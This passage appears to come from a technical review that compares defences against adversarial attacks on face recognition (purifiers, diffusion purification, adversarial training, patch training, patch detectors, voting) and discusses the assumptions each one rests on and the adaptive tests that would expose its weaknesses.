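The first loss falls as the cosine similarity *F* between the FaceNet embeddings of the purified and original faces rises. The second keeps the purified pixels close to the original ones and discourages large corrections. The third penalizes purified faces that the detector *D* scores as adversarial, on a scale from 0 (ordinary) to 1 (adversarial). The first loss has a weight of 10 and the others each have a weight of 1. The paper's algorithm listing replaces *D* with 1 − *D* in the third loss, which would have the opposite effect.

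Because the purifier estimates a change for every pixel, its output can also serve as a heatmap of suspected pixels. To check the estimates, Deb and colleagues compared them with the true perturbations from their own generator on 9,164 LFW photographs. The cosine similarity averaged 0.52, where 1 would mean the same pattern. At that similarity, subtracting even the best-scaled estimate leaves most of the perturbation in place:

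$$\sqrt{1-0.52^2} \approx 0.85$$

About 85% of the L2 norm would remain. Yet purified faces can match their owners again, even in examples with a lower similarity, probably because the heavily weighted recovery loss trains the purifier to move the embedding back whether or not the original pixels return. In the example images, the purifier mainly altered the eye colour and nose, and weakened the perturbation on the forehead. The heatmap may therefore partly show the purifier's own useful corrections rather than the attacker's changes to the photograph.

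### Finding a change and undoing it

The estimates were more accurate for local perturbations than for slight changes across the whole face. Deb and colleagues illustrate this with five examples but do not measure it over many images.

To undo a faint whole-face perturbation, the purifier must estimate whether the attacker raised or lowered each pixel value, which is hard because natural skin texture can hide a change of a few grey levels. Suppose every value changed by the same known amount. If the purifier gets the direction right for a share *p* of the values, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true perturbations is 2*p* − 1, so 76% accuracy gives 0.52 and 60% gives only 0.20. A patch 60 levels darker than the surrounding skin is much easier to find, and the estimate can stay near zero everywhere else.

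A strong local change can still be impossible to undo. If an attack can change each pixel value by at most 8, a value of 200 must originally have been between 192 and 208. If it can set the value freely, 200 could have come from anything. Two people with different eyes can then end up with identical pixels in the eye region, and the original eyes can't be recovered from those pixels. Brightness limits also destroy information. For example, adding 100 grey levels turns every value from 155 to 255 into 255.

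A purifier can use the rest of the face and what it learned from its training photographs to reconstruct plausible eyes, but they may not resemble that person's eyes. Recognition then depends on the parts of the face that the attacker left intact. Deb and colleagues found that larger perturbations were easier to detect but harder to purify.

### Purifying only flagged images

FaceGuard purifies a photograph only if its detector's score is high enough. Across six attacks, the method raised ArcFace's true accept rate (TAR) from 34.27% to 77.46% at a false accept rate of 0.1%. On 484,514 ordinary same-person pairs, TAR fell only from 99.82% to 99.81%, whereas five purifiers without FaceGuard's detector lowered it to between 93.71% and 97.54%.

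The tiny loss in TAR is little evidence of how well the purifier preserves ordinary faces, because the detector flagged only 0.31% of ordinary photographs. Even if purification had ruined every flagged photograph, TAR would have fallen by only about 0.3 percentage points, assuming those photographs appeared in a typical number of pairs. Purifying only flagged images also means that an attack that evades the detector reaches the matcher unpurified.

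Deb and colleagues report only the average TAR after purification, so the purifier's effect on each attack is unknown. Without any defence, TAR was 68.03% under landmark warping and 70.05% under SemanticAdv. Even if purification restored both to 99.82%, the other four attacks would have to average about 66% to produce the reported average. The purifier must therefore help considerably against attacks that add a perturbation, but it may do nothing for warped or redrawn faces. Subtraction is better suited to added perturbations because warping moves pixels instead of adding a pattern to them.

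The attacks were also designed to evade ArcFace alone. An adaptive attacker with full access could compute gradients through the detector, the purifier and the matcher together.

### Diffusion purification in 2026

Diffusion purification adds random noise to a photograph, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, ideally along with the perturbation. DiffPure, a 2022 method, led to many variants. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) refers to "DiffPure and follow-ups" as the defences for image models.

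The noise has to be strong enough to hide the perturbation. If it has the same standard deviation σ at every pixel, the difference between the noisy attacked image and the noisy original is easier to detect the larger this ratio is:

$$\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}$$

For a given noise strength, how well the noise hides a perturbation depends on the perturbation's L2 norm, not its location. Changing eyeglass frames by 100 grey levels, as in the earlier example, gives a norm about 3.2 times that of changing the whole image by 8. Hiding the change to the frames as well as the whole-image change therefore takes noise about 3.2 times as strong, and that noise also covers the parts of the face the attack left untouched.

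Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, argue that adding equal noise to every pixel is a basic flaw because it damages normal pixels. Their method varies the noise from pixel to pixel, based on an analysis of how the classifier works. This should work well against concentrated attacks if the analysis finds the right pixels.

More noise also makes it harder to restore the original subject. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, address this by mixing each denoising step Φ with a step *c* towards a point near the input image:

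$$\text{step}_i = (1-w_i)\,\Phi_i + w_i\,c_i$$

The weight *w* shrinks as the noise falls, and the pull towards the input stops before the end because the input still contains the perturbation. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the pull on until the end, accuracy under attack fell almost to zero. The target point also lies a small random distance from the input, so that the output is not pulled towards an exact copy of it.

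On the small CIFAR-10 photographs, the defended classifier was 90.22% accurate without an attack. With a budget of 8 grey levels, its accuracy under attack depended strongly on how the attacker computed gradients:

| Attack on NADD | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Approximate gradients through the purifier | 85.24% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks | 71.09% |
| PGD with full gradients, averaged over random noise | 59.52% |

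The first figure is more than 25 percentage points higher than the last, so it overstates security. On ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, accuracy was 76.23% without an attack and 44.23% under AutoAttack with a budget of 4. PGD was the stronger attack on CIFAR-10, so the 44.23% may also be too high. Purification took 1.08 seconds per image on an H100, a data-centre processor, compared with 46.98 seconds for the strongest earlier method.

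These scores don't carry over to face matching, because purification has to preserve the details that distinguish one person from another, not just an object's class. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) addresses faces from the attacker's side. It describes how the denoising in diffusion models weakens changes intended to prevent recognition, then presents changes designed to survive it. Diffusion models may therefore remove some face perturbations, but attackers can prepare for this. Measuring the protection would require placing the purifier in front of a face matcher and reporting TAR at a fixed FAR, with and without an adaptive attack.

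*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that existing purifiers are slow and work poorly against adversarial images whose perturbations are not limited to a small size. A large visible edit, such as a changed hair colour, can look like a normal part of the photograph, so a diffusion model may leave it in place.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches the matcher to give the right answer on attacked images. Yang and colleagues write it for face recognition as:

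$$\min_{\omega,W}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;L\big(f(x_i+\eta_i),\,y_i,\,W\big)$$

The inner maximization finds the perturbation η that most increases the loss on each training photograph. The outer minimization then adjusts the network's weights ω and the identity-classification weights *W* to reduce the loss on the perturbed photographs. Training alternates between these steps, using PGD to approximate the inner maximum.

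The condition under the maximum defines which perturbations the training covers. With ε = 8, the training covers any pattern that changes each pixel value by at most 8 grey levels, over the whole face or only part of it. It does not cover a single pixel changed by 20, or an eyebrow shifted so that the pixels along its edge change by 120. The matcher may still resist such changes, but its training gives no direct reason to expect that.

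Yang and colleagues measured how large a perturbation had to be to reverse a decision. The table compares their ordinary ArcFace model with the adversarially trained one, using the median for an iterative attack. The L2 figures are root-mean-square changes per value, in grey levels:

| ArcFace training | Ordinary accuracy | L∞, obfuscation | L∞, impersonation | L2, obfuscation | L2, impersonation |
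|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.7% | 1.72 | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Adversarial | 87.7% | 9.89 | 11.42 | 2.16 | 2.61 |

For obfuscation, adversarial training made the required L∞ perturbation 5.8 times as large but the L2 perturbation only 2.5 times as large, which is consistent with the use of an L∞ limit in training. Training also greatly reduced the matcher's accuracy on ordinary pairs, and it misjudged about one in eight of them.

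The two norms also give a rough idea of how concentrated the matcher's sensitivity is. By the straight-line estimate, the ratio of the required L∞ budget to the required root-mean-square change is:

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\|g\|_2}{\|g\|_1}$$

If a share ρ of the values had equal gradients and the rest had zero gradient, this ratio would be 1/√ρ. The ordinary model's ratio of 2.0 corresponds to 25% of the values, and the trained model's ratio of 4.6 corresponds to about 5%. Impersonation gives similar figures.

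The comparison suggests that training on L∞ perturbations leaves the matcher's remaining weakness in fewer pixels. An attack that concentrates its changes on those pixels could therefore have a larger advantage over a spread-out attack than it had before the training. The ratio does not show whether those pixels are on the eyes, the nose or elsewhere. The evidence is also limited because real gradients are less regular than the comparison assumes, iterative attacks go beyond the range where the linear approximation holds, and the two models may differ in other ways.

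### Why FaceGuard's comparison looks different

In the FaceGuard tests, adversarial training appeared to make ArcFace easier to attack. Under the six attacks, its true accept rate (TAR) was 11.23% with adversarial training and 34.27% without any defense. The adversarially trained matcher's TAR on ordinary pairs was 96.42%. Three related training methods reached 13.89% to 17.97% under attack.

Limited coverage of attack types cannot fully explain the retrained matcher's average TAR of 11.23% over all six attacks. Even if it had rejected every pair under the other four attacks, its TAR under landmark warping and SemanticAdv could have averaged at most 34%. The undefended ArcFace averaged 69% under the same two. Either the retraining harmed the matcher's response to these images, or the test conditions changed.

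Deb and colleagues do not give the perturbation budget they used to retrain ArcFace, or say whether they recomputed the attacks on the retrained network. Recomputed attacks could be much stronger than images designed for the original ArcFace. The match threshold for the retrained network is also unclear, because the paper mentions a fixed threshold set at a FAR of 0.1% but gives its value only for the original ArcFace.

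The training attack may also have been too weak. In a separate demonstration, Deb and colleagues trained FaceNet on one-step FGSM images, and its accuracy on unperturbed images fell only from 99.13% to 98.27%. One-step training can produce a network that resists FGSM but still fails against PGD. The 11.23% figure is therefore poor evidence about adversarial training in general, especially since Yang and colleagues found a large benefit from a documented PGD training procedure.

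### Changes outside the training set

Dabouei and colleagues tested their landmark warping on classifiers trained with pixel attacks. The table shows how often each attack succeeded:

| Training attack | FGSM | Warping with free landmarks | Warping with grouped landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 19.12% | 54.79% | 62.03% |
| FGSM from several models | 16.27% | 53.59% | 61.84% |
| PGD | 18.95% | 55.65% | 67.43% |

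Without a defence, grouped warping had succeeded in 99.96% of cases, so adversarial training helped, but the attack still succeeded most of the time. Dabouei and colleagues attribute this to warping's focus on the most important locations in the face. It is at least as plausible that the attack still worked because it moves facial features, which training on pixel changes does not teach a network to handle. The test moved all 68 landmarks, including those along the jaw, rather than only the most important ones.

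The comparison also favours warping, because FGSM takes one step while the warping attacks can take several, and grouped warping has no penalty on how far the features move. Comparing against PGD at several budgets would have been fairer.

*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) tested robust matchers with an attack that generates a new face. It targeted adversarially trained matchers from Yang and colleagues' library and a certifiably robust matcher, which has a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation below a stated size can change its decision. The paper reports potential vulnerabilities even in the certified matcher. This does not contradict the guarantee, because a newly generated face can differ from any particular photograph by far more than the certified limit.

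Kilany and Mahfouz likewise say that adversarial training works against specific attacks but is vulnerable to others, and they add that it takes longer than ordinary training.

### Training with local patches

Developers can instead train against strong changes in a small area. The training loss then includes a mask, and the attacker can set the pixels inside it freely. Developers need a way to choose the mask's position, since testing every position in every training step would be very slow.

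Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020), in *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations*, trained a face matcher with randomly placed patches covering 2% to 20% of the image. Training on real pairs of photographs alone failed because the matcher overfitted to its training images. One likely problem is that photographs of two people often differ in pose, hair or background, so the network can tell them apart without learning facial features that remain useful when a patch is added.

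To remove these shortcuts, the method uses a generator with disentangled representations, which means that it stores identity separately from everything else in the picture. Take photographs *x* and *t* of two different people. The generator makes a reconstruction *y* of the first, and a new picture *u* that combines the first person's identity with the second picture's pose, hair and background. The loss is:

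$$L = \|F(x+M_x\odot\delta_x)-F(y)\|_2^2 + \max\big\{m-\|F(t+M_t\odot\delta_t)-F(u)\|_2^2,\;0\big\}$$

Here *F* gives the embedding, and the patches δ, placed inside the random masks *M*, raise the loss. Training the network to lower the loss brings the embeddings of *x* and *y* together and pushes those of *t* and *u* at least a margin *m* apart. Since *t* and *u* share nearly everything except identity, the network has to use the face to tell them apart.

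The table gives AUC scores for telling same-person from different-person pairs under impersonation attacks. A separate method, which searches for damaging patch positions during training, serves as a comparison:

| Training | No attack | Eyeglasses (2.6% of the image) | Square patch (2.5%) | Eye patch (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pairs, no attacks | 97.7% | 59.0% | 69.5% | 65.7% |
| Real pairs, random patches | 88.6% | 70.4% | 70.0% | 57.1% |
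| Real pairs, searched positions | 96.7% | 84.3% | 83.1% | 87.9% |
| Generated pairs, random patches | 97.8% | 86.8% | 85.0% | 89.3% |

Patch training greatly improved resistance without lowering accuracy on ordinary pairs. Using a generator was only 1 to 3 percentage points better than searching for patch positions, on photographs of 27 people. Training the matcher took about 11 hours with the generator, but training the generator took another 14, so the total was about the same as the search method's 25 hours.

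When the attacker could choose where to put the square patch, the most effective positions were mostly around the eyes. Obfuscation attacks, which have no single target to reach, remained a serious weakness. At a false positive rate of 5%, the new method resisted only 25.2% of these attacks, and the search method resisted 19.8%.

Random noise of up to 10 grey levels over the whole image lowered the AUC only to 96.5%. That noise was not optimized against the matcher, so the result does not show resistance to whole-image PGD.

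### Checking random pieces of the image

Xie, Luo and Lu (2023), in *A Random-patch based Defense Strategy Against Physical Attacks for Face Recognition Systems*, detect attacks by checking random patches of each face. Two random points define the lines that divide the face into nine rectangles of varying size. The system enlarges each rectangle, checks it separately, and rejects the whole image if it flags any of them. An attacker therefore has to make all nine rectangles look ordinary without knowing in advance how the face will be divided.

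The tests used attacks confined to the forehead or an eyeglass frame. All the detectors caught nearly every attack designed to fool only the matcher. When the attacker also had the detector's parameters, these were the shares they missed:

| Detector | Forehead attacks missed | Eyeglass attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 100% | 99.14% |
| Nine equal pieces | 95.25% | 68.63% |
| Nine random pieces | 59.13% | 36.50% |

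Random cuts helped, but more than half of the forehead attacks still succeeded. An attacker could probably succeed more often by averaging gradients over many possible cuts, much as PGD averaged over random noise in the diffusion tests.

The detector wrongly rejected none of the 526 ordinary faces in this test. However, because one flagged piece is enough to reject an image, checking more pieces can raise the false-alarm rate. If each of nine pieces had an independent false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 0.9% of ordinary images would be wrongly rejected. In another test, a version trained on CelebA rejected 3.75% of ordinary faces from a different dataset, VGGFace.

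The method also requires visible evidence in each altered piece. Xie and colleagues designed it for physical attacks, which can use the full brightness range. Whole-image PGD would alter all nine pieces, but perhaps too faintly for a detector trained on hats and glasses to detect.

### Voting over partly covered copies

A voting defence makes many copies of a photograph, covers a different part of each, and combines the decisions. If a local attack affects only a minority of the copies, the others can outvote them. This defence can provide a certificate against patches up to a stated size, but Arvinte and colleagues note that certified patch defences for classifiers reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

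Suppose each copy of a face image 112 pixels wide shows only a vertical strip 12 pixels wide. Starting a strip at every column, and letting it wrap around at the edge, gives 112 copies. A patch *m* columns wide can touch at most:

$$m+12-1$$

A patch 18 columns wide touches 29 copies. If 90 of the 112 copies originally voted that two photographs match, at least 61 of those votes remain after the attack, which is still a majority. This holds whatever the attacker draws inside the patch.

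A whole-image attack changes all 112 copies, so no vote is guaranteed to stay the same and the certificate no longer applies. The defence may still work if the change in each strip is too weak to reverse that strip's vote.

An attack on the eyes, nose and mouth together can also exceed the limit, even though it leaves much of the face unchanged. If these features span 56 columns, the attack touches 67 copies and could reduce the 90 votes to 23. Separate changes can have a similar effect while covering less area. Four stickers, each 6 columns wide and far enough apart, alter 24 columns but touch 68 copies.

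Narrower strips would leave more copies untouched, but each copy would contain less of the face. Ozturk and colleagues found with their smallest patches that pieces from the corners of the image give results little better than guessing, so many of the votes would be unreliable.

The opposite design covers one block and leaves the rest visible. It works only if the block hides the entire attack in at least some copies, but a block large enough to cover the eyes, nose and mouth would also hide much of what identifies the person.

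### The assumptions side by side

| Defence | Assumption about the change | Cost on ordinary faces | Test that would expose a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceGuard's purifier | The detector flags it, and enough of the original face remains | TAR falls from 99.82% to 99.81% | Attack the detector, purifier and matcher together, with both faint whole-face changes and strong changes around the eyes |
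| Diffusion purification with equal noise | Its L2 norm is small compared with the noise | Unknown for NADD, which was tested on objects and animals | Measure TAR at a fixed FAR under eyeglass attacks, with full gradients averaged over the noise |
| Adversarial training under L∞ | No value changes by more than the training budget | ArcFace's accuracy falls from 99.7% to 87.7% | Use L2 attacks masked to facial features, and landmark warping |
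| Patch training with generated pairs | It covers one small area, though it can be strong there | No loss in AUC (97.7% without patch training, 97.8% with it) | Run obfuscation attacks with larger masks, and whole-image PGD |
| Random-piece detector | At least one piece contains clear evidence | No false rejections among 526 faces, but 3.75% on another collection | Average the attack over many random cuts, and try faint whole-image changes |
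| Voting over covered copies | It touches only a minority of the copies | Lower accuracy, because each narrow strip shows little of the face | Attack the eyes, nose and mouth together, use several separated stickers, or change the whole image |
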